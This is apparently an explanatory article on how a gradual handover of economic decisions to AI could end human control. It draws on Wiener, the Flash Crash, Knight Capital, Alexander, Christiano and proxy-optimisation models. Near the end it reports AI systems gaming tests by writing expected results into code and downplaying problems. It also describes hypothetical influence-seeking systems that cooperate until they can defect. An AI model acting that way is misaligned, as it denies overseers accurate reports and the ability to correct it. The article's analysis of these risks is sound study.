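# How a gradual handover to an automated economy could end human control

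## The scenario and the terms needed to follow it

A gradual handover to an automated economy is a scenario in which firms and governments pass economic decisions to AI systems a few at a time, until people can no longer steer the result or take the decisions back. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, because the system forecasts better than the planning office, buys more cheaply, or responds to a rival's price cut overnight. The people who used to make those decisions leave or move to other work, and other firms come to rely on the machines' speed. After enough steps, the economy still runs, perhaps very productively, but nobody can change its direction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "passive" loss of control for cases where AI decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses "erosion of control".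 *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term in its title and extends the argument from the economy to states and culture.

### Tasks, decisions and control

"Handover" here means the step-by-step transfer of economic decisions, and not only tasks, from people to AI systems. A factory that buys a welding robot has automated a task, but someone still chooses what to weld, how much, and when to stop. If the factory lets software choose how many pumps to build, it has delegated a decision, even if people do all the welding. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly distinguishes delegation from just splitting work into pieces, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility.

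Tomašev and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, also list features that make work safer or riskier to delegate, two of which matter a good deal for what follows. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. A firm can discard a draft email, but it cannot easily take back a financial trade. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to check the outcome. A computer can check a mathematical proof, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision.

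"Human control" means people's practical ability to notice what the economy is doing, decide that it should change, and change it. These three parts closely match the control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) takes from engineering and management theory. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, commanding a machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The paper's example is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. Control also depends on which person or group is meant, and at what level. A firm's owners may get exactly the returns they want while the town around its factory has no say in what the firm does.

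### One manufacturer, step by step

A hypothetical company that makes water pumps has a planning office, a purchasing department and a board. It starts by buying an AI system that forecasts demand, which modestly reduces the unsold stock in its warehouse. The planners see the forecast next to their own figures and can compare both with actual sales at the end of the month. If the system disappoints, the company cancels the subscription and goes back to its spreadsheets.

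A year later the system also recommends orders, including how many castings to buy from one supplier and how many motors from another. The company runs out of parts less often, and a buyer still sees each order and can approve or refuse it. That power becomes less useful as the number of orders grows, because a buyer working an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each of forty orders but only about fourteen seconds for each of two thousand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision by a person "in the loop" as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and says it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows.

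Evidence from other fields supports this. The same work recounts an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave participants pretrial case files, some with an algorithmic risk score and some without. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and they anchored on it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites military officers who approved the outputs of targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, without examining how the system had classified its targets. Purchasing is very different from court decisions or war, and buyers get feedback that judges often lack, since a wrong part turns up at the loading dock. But a buyer with fourteen seconds and a ready answer on the screen is in much the same position as those officers. Reversal is still easy at this stage, because the buyers know the suppliers and could return to their own judgement within weeks.

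If the buyers accept nearly every recommendation, their approval starts to look like a needless delay, and the company lets the system place the orders. People now work "on the loop", which means they watch for exceptions and step in when the system flags one. The company saves most of the purchasing payroll and can buy copper at three in the morning when the price dips. Managers see flagged exceptions and monthly spending, but nobody checks ordinary orders any more. To go back, the company would have to hire and train buyers and persuade suppliers to deal with them, even though the suppliers have since rebuilt their order desks around machine-readable requests.

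*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) puts this stage into two short equations. The first gives an organisation's cost at time $t$:

$$C(t) = w_H H(t) + w_A A(t) + L(t)$$

$H$ is human review effort, $A$ is the volume of work that goes through AI, $L$ is the cost of delay, and the two $w$ terms are weights. A firm under competition makes $C$ as small as it can while keeping up its service. Human review costs money in the first term and, because it is slow, again in the last, so a firm that cuts it saves twice. The other equation concerns the way back:

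$$m_i(t+1) = m_i(t) + \delta s_i(t)$$

$s_i$ is the share of tasks that system $i$ handles, and $m_i$ is how far everything around it has adapted to it, through staff cuts, forgotten exception procedures, and software built for machine-made inputs. As long as $\delta$ is positive and the system is in use, $m_i$ rises, and reversal costs more each year even if the original decision was provisional. The equation has no term for a company that pays to keep its manual procedures in practice. A company can do this, but the expense adds to $H$, which its rivals are cutting.

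Next, the system starts setting prices. It responds to a competitor's discount within minutes, and margins rise. Managers see margins, sales volumes and a sample of prices. They do not see why a pump costs four per cent more in one region on a Tuesday, and an accurate explanation might involve thousands of variables. If the company went back to a price list that people revise every quarter, its competitors' systems would undercut any price that was too high, and the company would be left with unprofitable customers where its prices were too low.

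Finally, the system chooses investments and suppliers, including where to build the next production line and which foundry gets the ten-year contract. People are "over the loop", meaning that the board sets an objective, such as return on capital over five years, and reviews the totals. The company benefits because the system can compare far more options than a committee could. Many of its suppliers have automated the same decisions, so machines negotiate delivery slots, contract terms and even the design of parts with each other. A director who asks why the company left its old foundry receives an accurate answer, but nobody at the company can assess it because the last employee who had visited a foundry has retired. To reverse the handover, the company would now have to rebuild several professions internally and find suppliers who will still negotiate at human speed, while competitors carry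 on as before.

The correction delay, which is the time between something going wrong and an effective human response, has grown during the handover. Earlier, a bad forecast showed up at the end of the month and a planner fixed it the next morning. Suppose the system now buys all its motors from factories on one flood plain. No report to the board shows this, so the directors may not find out until the factories flood, and may then need years to find other suppliers.

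### Authority on paper

The board never gave up a legal power at any step. It can still overrule any order and dismiss the software vendor. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. They wrote about human subordinates, and the factors they list as shifting real authority downwards include overload and urgent decisions. The pump company's buyers faced both in its second year. In Aghion and Tirole's account, this shift leads the subordinate to show more initiative but also means the superior loses control.

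Formal authority can survive the loss of any one part of human control, because the company's statutes stay as they were before it bought any software. If the directors don't notice the flood risk, they still have the right to stop the purchases on the flood plain but no reason to use it. If they can notice but not decide, they see that prices in one region look odd but have no basis for judging whether other prices would be better, so they defer to the system that set the prices. If they notice the flood risk and vote unanimously to move the contracts, they may still find that no other supplier can deliver for three years.

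People other than the board might also want a change. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) faults the literature on human oversight for focusing on the person who operates the system. It argues that the more important question is whether the people who live with a decision can understand, question and reshape it. By that standard, the foundry's former workers have a problem well before the board loses control.

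### What keeps the process going

"Competitive pressure" means that those who delegate less than their rivals lose business, capital or power. Suppose the pump company earns a profit of five per cent on its sales, and a rival saves three per cent of its sales by automating purchasing. The rival can cut its price by three per cent and earn the same profit. If the pump company matches that price without automating, it loses more than half its profit. Its directors may dislike automation and still adopt it, since a company that refuses for long enough will go out of business. The pressure exists only where delegation is cheaper or better. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-stakes work, the cost of rigorously monitoring automated systems may make human workers the cheaper choice.

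A "proxy" is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as using profit to stand in for value to customers. The pump company needs one as soon as it tells the system to set prices, because margin is easy to measure and how well it treats customers is not. Most decisions that raise margin also serve customers. But the system may also find that owners of older pumps cannot switch brands and will pay triple for a replacement seal. If it charges them that much, the board will still receive correct figures, but margin will rise while customers end up worse off.

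One remedy is a system that pursues the purpose behind the figure. "Intent alignment" means that an AI system is trying to do what the person or body it works for wants. A pricing system with this property would ask the board about the seals. The board might answer that the company hoped for loyal customers and would rather forgo the money, or that a competitor already charges triple and the company cannot afford to be generous. In both cases the system does what its company wants. Intent alignment describes the relation between one system and whoever it serves. It does not cover what happens when thousands of companies have such systems and each company most wants to avoid falling behind.

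### How this differs from a sudden takeover

Discussions of losing control to AI have mostly concerned a sudden takeover, in which an AI system, or several acting together, has goals that its makers did not intend. It conceals them while it is weak and then seizes enough power that nobody can stop it. The pump company loses control without any of this happening. Its purchasing system answers every question truthfully. The foundry's system and the pump company's system bargain against each other and share no plan. There is also no single date on which control passed. A director who searched the minutes would find a series of approvals, each with a savings figure attached. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) says that AI decision-makers may come into wide use without any person intending harm either.

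The difference affects what counts as losing control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The pump company has not lost control by that test, because it can switch off its purchasing model at any time, even though it could not fill its orders the next morning. Chin and colleagues therefore separate control over AI systems from control over the things people care about, and argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. One of their examples is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence.

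Slow accounts of AI catastrophe also differ from one another. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event brings irreversible collapse. The handover also builds up gradually, but it needs no trigger or collapse, and economic output could rise throughout.

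The scenario does not rule out deceptive systems. One could easily operate in a company where people no longer read the orders.

### Why survival might not be enough

Some writers would call the end of this process an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived through it in comfort. Kasirzadeh uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of the term, which includes extinction and any other unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. If people can never again change the direction of their economy, they can't correct what it neglects or choose a future they might have preferred. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the loss of control as "potentially" such a catastrophe and notes that people disagree about how serious the problem is.

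The label fits a little awkwardly, because Ord also writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", and a gradual handover has no obvious decisive moment. Perhaps it would be the last day when reversing the handover was still practical, though nobody would recognise it at the time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent human disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and compatible with survival and material prosperity. It requires that people lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and, permanently, every realistic means of regaining it. Delegation and dependence are not enough to establish this. The paper uses two quantities to keep the conditions separate. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, between 0 and 1, is how much effective influence people have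 at time $t$. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence, given that a hazardous process such as a handover is under way, so the probability of permanent loss is $1 - Q_{\text{agency}}$. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale for $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, and they grant that any assessment involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. For example, a reader who thinks that most people have little say over the economy today will judge the potential loss to be smaller.

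Because of this distinction, a very low $H_{\text{agency}}$ does not by itself show that a country is close to the endpoint. A country might have a very low $H_{\text{agency}}$ and still be some way from the endpoint if its companies could rebuild their purchasing departments in three years, even if doing so caused a deep recession. To reach the endpoint, the country would also have to lose the ability to rebuild.

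## 1960 to 2018: machine speed and the idea of an economy without people

The idea that people can keep the right to stop a machine and still be too slow to use it goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. Wiener was arguing against the view that people can interfere with machines at any time because they built them. He accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine eventually, but he warned that the machine may finish its task long before they do. Their criticism would then come too late to prevent anything. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react and stop.

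This can happen even when the machine is faster than its owner but no cleverer. Wiener also distinguished the power to act from the information people need to know when to act. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but cannot stand, because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, a machine's owner may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. No deception is involved, and the factory does exactly what its owner asked for, but output turns out to be a bad proxy for profit.

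Wiener concluded that if people use a machine too fast for them to interfere with, they had "better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. So the less people can intervene, the more important it is to get the purpose right at the start. He came closer to describing a takeover in another passage, where he supposed that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have dominated their less intelligent masters. He feared the same from increasingly capable machines, which the bottle factory example doesn't require.

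### How an error grows during the delay

A simple model shows why the correction delay matters so much. Suppose an error starts at size $E_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, and people put an end to it $D$ days after it began. By then its size is

$$E(D) = E_0 \times 2^{D/d}$$

An error that doubles daily can grow to 4 times its original size if reviews happen every two days, and to 128 times if they happen weekly. A company that switches to weekly reviews cuts its reviewing work by about 70 per cent, but its errors can grow 32 times larger before anyone catches them.

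How much an error grows depends only on the ratio of $D$ to $d$. If the company buys software that runs twice as fast, and errors spread twice as fast, an error will be 16,384 times its original size by the weekly review. To keep it at 128 times, people would have to respond in half the time. Wiener made the same point without numbers when he wrote that human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance.

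The formula also gives the longest delay a company can survive. If a loss of $L$ would bankrupt it, people must act within

$$D_{\max} = d \log_2 \frac{L}{E_0}$$

If an error causes a loss of \$1,000 that doubles daily, a company that can absorb \$1 million has just under ten days to stop it. A company that can absorb a thousand times as much has only about ten more days.

In the model, the error keeps doubling at the same rate without limit, the review always finds it, and the fix works at once. Many real errors grow more slowly. Wiener's factory adds roughly the same number of unwanted bottles every day, so a weekly review finds three and a half times as many as a review every two days, and production has to stop when the warehouse is full. Doubling is more plausible where other systems take the error as input, for instance if a foundry's software treats the pump company's mistaken order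 as a sign of rising demand and places larger orders of its own. The model also treats checking as free, but by 2026 some economists were studying what happens when checking work costs more than doing it.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, fifty years to the day after *Science* published Wiener's article, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report by the US futures and securities regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the report, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program set its pace of selling at 9 per cent of the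 trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

Trading volume is a poor measure of how many traders are willing to buy, because it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The more they traded, the faster the program sold. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the traders who bought and sold within the day and kept their positions small never held more than a net 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb a sale of this size. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

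The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to react. Craig Donohue, then chief executive of CME Group, whose Chicago exchange traded the contracts, told regulators that the final six index points were lost in five milliseconds (*Statement of Craig S. Donohue*, 2010). An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no sales went through until an auction had set a new opening price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the contract gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

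The pause came before the recovery, but that doesn't prove it caused the recovery. However, the fund company's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, as the trade publication FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so prices did not recover merely because the seller had stopped. Shares without an effective halt also kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture, but Donohue believed orders then went to other venues with no comparable protection. More than two minutes after the E-mini had turned around, Accenture traded at one cent.

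Donohue had an obvious interest in praising his own exchange's safeguard, but the regulators reached much the same view in their report, excerpted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). They concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess their strategies and give algorithms time to reset. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short after a big news event.

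People made a second, slower correction after the market closed, when officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40 p.m. SEC testimony gave an early count of 286 affected securities.

### Knight Capital

The second event had no automatic halt. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its losses to an ordinary mistake in late July 2012, when a technician copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part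 of the program and never retested the function.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without limit. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It unintentionally bought about \$3.5 billion of some shares and sold about \$3.15 billion of others. It lost more than \$460 million, or about \$10 million for each minute it took to stop the orders.

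From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in an account that was supposed to hold at most \$2 million. They could not quickly work out where the positions came from, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The doubling model assumes that a human response ends the error, so it leaves out the possibility that a response makes the error worse.

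### Why the damage stayed limited

Neither event depended on a deceptive system, and both had limited consequences, partly because securities trading is a narrow activity. Share sales are entries in a record, and officials could cancel thousands of them in one evening. The prices a few minutes earlier also gave them an agreed standard for deciding which trades were mistakes. Knight's errors moved the price of 75 stocks by more than 5 per cent, but the direct loss fell on one firm. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, as Finextra reported in *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

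A wider handover removes this condition almost by definition. If automated companies spend five years building the wrong factories, no official can undo the construction. Many industries would make the same mistake at once, so there might be no financially healthy investors outside them to organise a rescue.

Companies could build many more automatic halts into a more automated economy, but each halt would need a number to trigger it. The exchange in Chicago used a price range of six index points in either direction, and it could stop trading for five seconds with almost no disruption. It is much harder to choose a number that would show that an economy had stopped serving people, particularly if output and profits were rising. A pause long enough for people to investigate would also interrupt deliveries of food and medicine. Shares kept falling on other venues despite the Chicago halt, and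 a country that halted its automated companies might similarly see their customers move to a country that did not.

The third condition was that people could take over. Exchange officials knew what a sensible share price looked like, and Knight's technicians eventually stopped the orders, though clumsily and at great expense. People gradually lose this ability during a handover, as they did at the pump company.

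The events also give some grounds for optimism. Five weeks after the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The rule applied on every venue, which dealt with the gap Donohue had described. But regulators acted this quickly after a dramatic failure on a known date, and a slow handover may never produce such a failure.

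### Firms that buy, sell and own without people

Traders in 2010 still worked for human clients, however fast their software was. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked whether an economy could lose even that connection. He had described the pressure behind such a loss in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay named after a god of child sacrifice. When rivals compete hard enough for one thing, any of them can get ahead by giving up something else they value, and the others have to do the same or lose. In the end nobody is ahead, and all have lost what they gave up. In the pump trade this might be the buyers' visits to foundries, which every company would like to keep but none can keep if its rivals drop them.

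In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander applied this kind of reasoning to a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software that runs the business. Each replacement raises profits. An automated investment fund then buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, there would still be mines, railways, loans and economic growth, but no person would want anything the economy was making.

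For the last step, Alexander imagined one company that uses steel to make mining robots and another that uses mining robots to make steel. They could keep trading with each other, for money or by barter, even if no one else wanted steel or robots. The pair could grow only if each robot produced more steel in its working life than it took to build and run its replacement. Alexander said he did not know whether a whole economy could form a loop like this.

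He also raised two objections to his own idea. The first companies must have sold to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers should end with a person. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. Likewise, however many funds own other funds, a person must have made the first investment. Alexander thought people could drop out of the economy only by accident. He suggested that if a hundred layers of companies stand between a mine and a human customer, and each is slightly off from what the next one wants, what the mine does may end up very far from what the customer wants. As an invented example, if each layer served 99 per cent of the purpose it received and the losses multiplied, about 37 per cent would remain after a hundred layers. The calculation shows only that small errors can add up to a large one, since real errors might partly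 cancel out and customers can refuse to buy.

A reader called Graeme objected in the comments that nobody can replace the consumer. Even if most people became economically obsolete, he argued, the economy would still include a few million exceptionally wealthy owners of the first AI systems. He added that the economy can change only as fast as people put AI in charge, which leaves time to choose something else. His first point seems right as an argument against an economy entirely without people, but an economy that serves a few million owners would leave billions of others without a say. His second point is less reassuring, because people make those decisions under competitive pressure.

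Alexander thought that governments might give every citizen shares in the automated economy, and that this would be a really good outcome, at least for a time. In his scenario, the danger came later, when companies programmed to maximise shareholder value became more intelligent than their regulators and found a loophole in every rule. In the worst case, such a company might even destroy humanity, if other automated companies could replace people as investors. So people could lose control of the economy without deception or a coordinated takeover, but the catastrophe depends on superintelligent systems whose goals conflict with human interests.

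He did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around it. The essay was still influential. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) mentions it among earlier work and introduces the idea of a production web, a group of companies that trade mainly with one another.

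### Structural risk

Discussions of AI policy at the time usually divided dangers into misuse, where someone does harm on purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Alexander's battery company fits neither category until its software goes wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed a "structural" perspective for such cases, which looks at how a technology changes the conditions under which people compete and how those conditions affect the way they use the technology.

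Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system in 1914. Timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the case shows how a technology can leave people less time to reconsider, even when it works as intended.

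They test for a structural risk by asking what would happen if one person had behaved differently. A less malicious user or a more careful engineer could greatly reduce the danger from misuse or an accident, but a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The pump company is in a similar position because a new board that distrusted automation would still face the same cheaper rival.

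They also applied the idea to a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

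The Uber case also shows a weakness of the classification, since the crash was an accident as well, and a bolder engineer might have left the automatic braking on. Most disasters mix bad incentives with carelessness, and there is no agreed way to measure how much each contributed. The concept is more useful for choosing remedies. If incentives are the main problem, better engineering will not be enough, and someone has to change the incentives for all competitors at once.

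Within a country, legislatures, courts and regulators can impose a common rule, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that regulators often lacked the money and expertise. No authority can do so between countries. They quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". But they noted that rival states have sometimes agreed to limit a dangerous technology, at least for a while, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol.

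## 2019 to 2021: getting what can be measured, and checking machines with machines

If competition pushes companies to delegate, the outcome depends heavily on what the machines are good at. In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning would be much better at reaching goals people can measure than goals they can't. He thought the common image of a sudden takeover was probably wrong. Part I of his two-part alternative, "You get what you measure", is close to the gradual handover.

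### Why trial and error favours measurable goals

In Christiano's example, someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work, or build a model that predicts his behaviour and search it for whatever would win his vote. Both methods need only a result that appears soon and can be counted. But suppose they want to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. Success can't be counted, and the consequences may take decades to appear. Whoever helps him has to understand why one choice would turn out better than another, and trial and error alone doesn't teach them that.

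People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. The pump company's software could test hundreds of prices for a replacement seal and learn within weeks which one earns the most, but it has no comparable way to learn whether customers will still trust the company in fifteen years.

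Christiano contrasted several other pairs of goals, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, or increasing one's wealth on paper and increasing one's effective control over resources. He thought that people still have a powerful influence on what happens when they reason and argue about the future they want. They would lose that influence if their reasoning improved more slowly than the methods it competes with.

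### How the proxies come apart

Christiano applied this to four institutions. Companies are supposed to deliver value to consumers, with profit as the proxy, but eventually the most profitable methods are manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors try to use their profits from these companies to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Police forces reduce complaints and get people to report feeling safer, eventually by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain. Legislators pass laws that seem to solve problems, until the easiest way to achieve this is to make the problems harder for voters to see.

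Each proxy works at first. A police force that prevents burglaries will also receive fewer complaints. The proxy starts to fail when real improvements become difficult and a wide search finds easier ways to improve the measurement.

Part I therefore contains plenty of deception, but it emerges through trial and error because it raises a score. It doesn't require any system to hide a goal of its own, or the company's software and the investors' advisers to share a plan.

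For a while, people manage to repair the proxies. They recognise a problem, choose a better measure and add rules against abuse. The pump company might include complaints in its pricing target and forbid the software to charge more than double for spare parts. As the economy grows more complex, people can no longer find the faults themselves, so they hand that job to machines as well. Those machines also learn by trial and error and need a measurable target, such as the number of faults reported. Eventually, millions of systems oppose any large reform because it would lower their scores. A country that slows down while others don't falls behind economically and militarily.

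Christiano thought there might never be a moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. They would be getting richer for a while. Many would vaguely sense that something was wrong and might support reforms, but these would be badly aimed. Experts would reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' long-term purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, since the early stages would look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying.

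Part II concerns systems that seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in order to be given more of it. Such systems would behave usefully until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. They would then stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. The gradual loss of control in Part I could happen without any of this. Christiano expected the two problems to interact, though, and he saw no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that no longer pursues the proxy.

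### Would people reject a bad result?

At the end of 2019, a critic on the forum LessWrong answered Part I with a story about George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented a practical method for solving large optimisation problems. Dantzig let a computer plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever menu it produced. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. The critic expected people to treat AI the same way, applying it widely, noticing where it fails and keeping it for the problems it solves.

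Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, however, so he could check the diet before following it, and nobody needs expertise to see that 500 gallons of vinegar is a mistake. The pump company's software puts its prices into effect, and a price that is four per cent too high looks ordinary.

The critic also saw no sign of Part I in 2019, although companies were already using a lot of machine learning. One reply was that Christiano's scenario begins only when AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent. That may be right, but it would make the scenario hard to test before it is too late to avoid. There is now better small-scale evidence for the mechanism. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into their code or downplaying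 problems. People found these failures and can respond to them, so they belong to the period when problems can still be fixed.

The critic's last objection was that Christiano had picked one weakness of machine learning out of many. Machine learning also needed enormous amounts of data, and nobody had predicted a catastrophe from that. Tobias Baumann made the related point, in the comments on *What failure looks like*, that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that the weakness was not a necessary feature of AI. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with methods that try many things and do more of what works. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that human values might be a complicated combination of measurable goals and models of the world, in which case good proxies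 could capture them. Part I therefore depends partly on a technical forecast, and it becomes less likely if AI systems learn to do what people mean.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared a badly specified goal for an AI system with an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. Such contracts still work fairly well because laws and customs outside them help fill the gaps. A sales manager told to raise the margin on seals, for example, knows that this doesn't include bribing a safety inspector. The paper proposed research on AI systems that could fill gaps in their instructions in the same way.

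### When a higher score means a worse result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study how much harm an incomplete goal can do. The state of the world, $s$, is a list of $L$ attributes that people value, and their utility $U(s)$ goes up with each one. Limited resources impose a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, and each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. People give a machine a proxy for $U$ that covers only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the machine gradually changes the world to push the proxy as high as it can.

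They proved that if this process settles down, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. This happens even if the machine isn't hostile to anything. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources for an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled down.

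Suppose the pump company divides 100 units of effort, putting $m$ into something it measures, such as sales, and $u$ into something it does not, such as the durability of its pumps. The true value is $\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}$, and the proxy is $\sqrt{m}$. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on the same thing adds less than the one before.

| Measured effort $m$ | Unmeasured effort $u$ | Proxy | True value |
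|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At the start, the company neglects sales, and moving a unit of effort there adds about twice as much value as the lost durability takes away. Value is highest when effort is split evenly between the two. By the time 90% of effort goes to sales, each further unit moved loses about three times as much value as it adds. At the end, the proxy has more than doubled and the true value is a quarter lower than at the start.

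A manager who sees only the proxy sees it rise at every step. A careful manager who also investigates the true value after the first few steps will find that this has risen too, and may reasonably decide that further investigations aren't worth the money. All the reports are accurate, so the example doesn't depend on deception, and it involves only one machine.

Value in the example never falls below 10, because the company can't put less than zero effort into durability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when the harm has no limit, and found that this takes two conditions. For every level of utility $x$, the set

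$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge x\}$$

must be compact. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result must become either impossible or worse than $x$. The other condition is that at least one attribute outside the proxy can fall low enough. If both hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below whatever level one cares to name.

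In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it shows only that people would be worse off if the lower limits were low enough, not that they actually will be. It is too strong because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly do harm in such cases. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute outside the proxy is above its minimum today and every achievable state in which that attribute falls to its minimum is worse than today's. Relentless optimisation of the proxy must then end in a state worse than today's.

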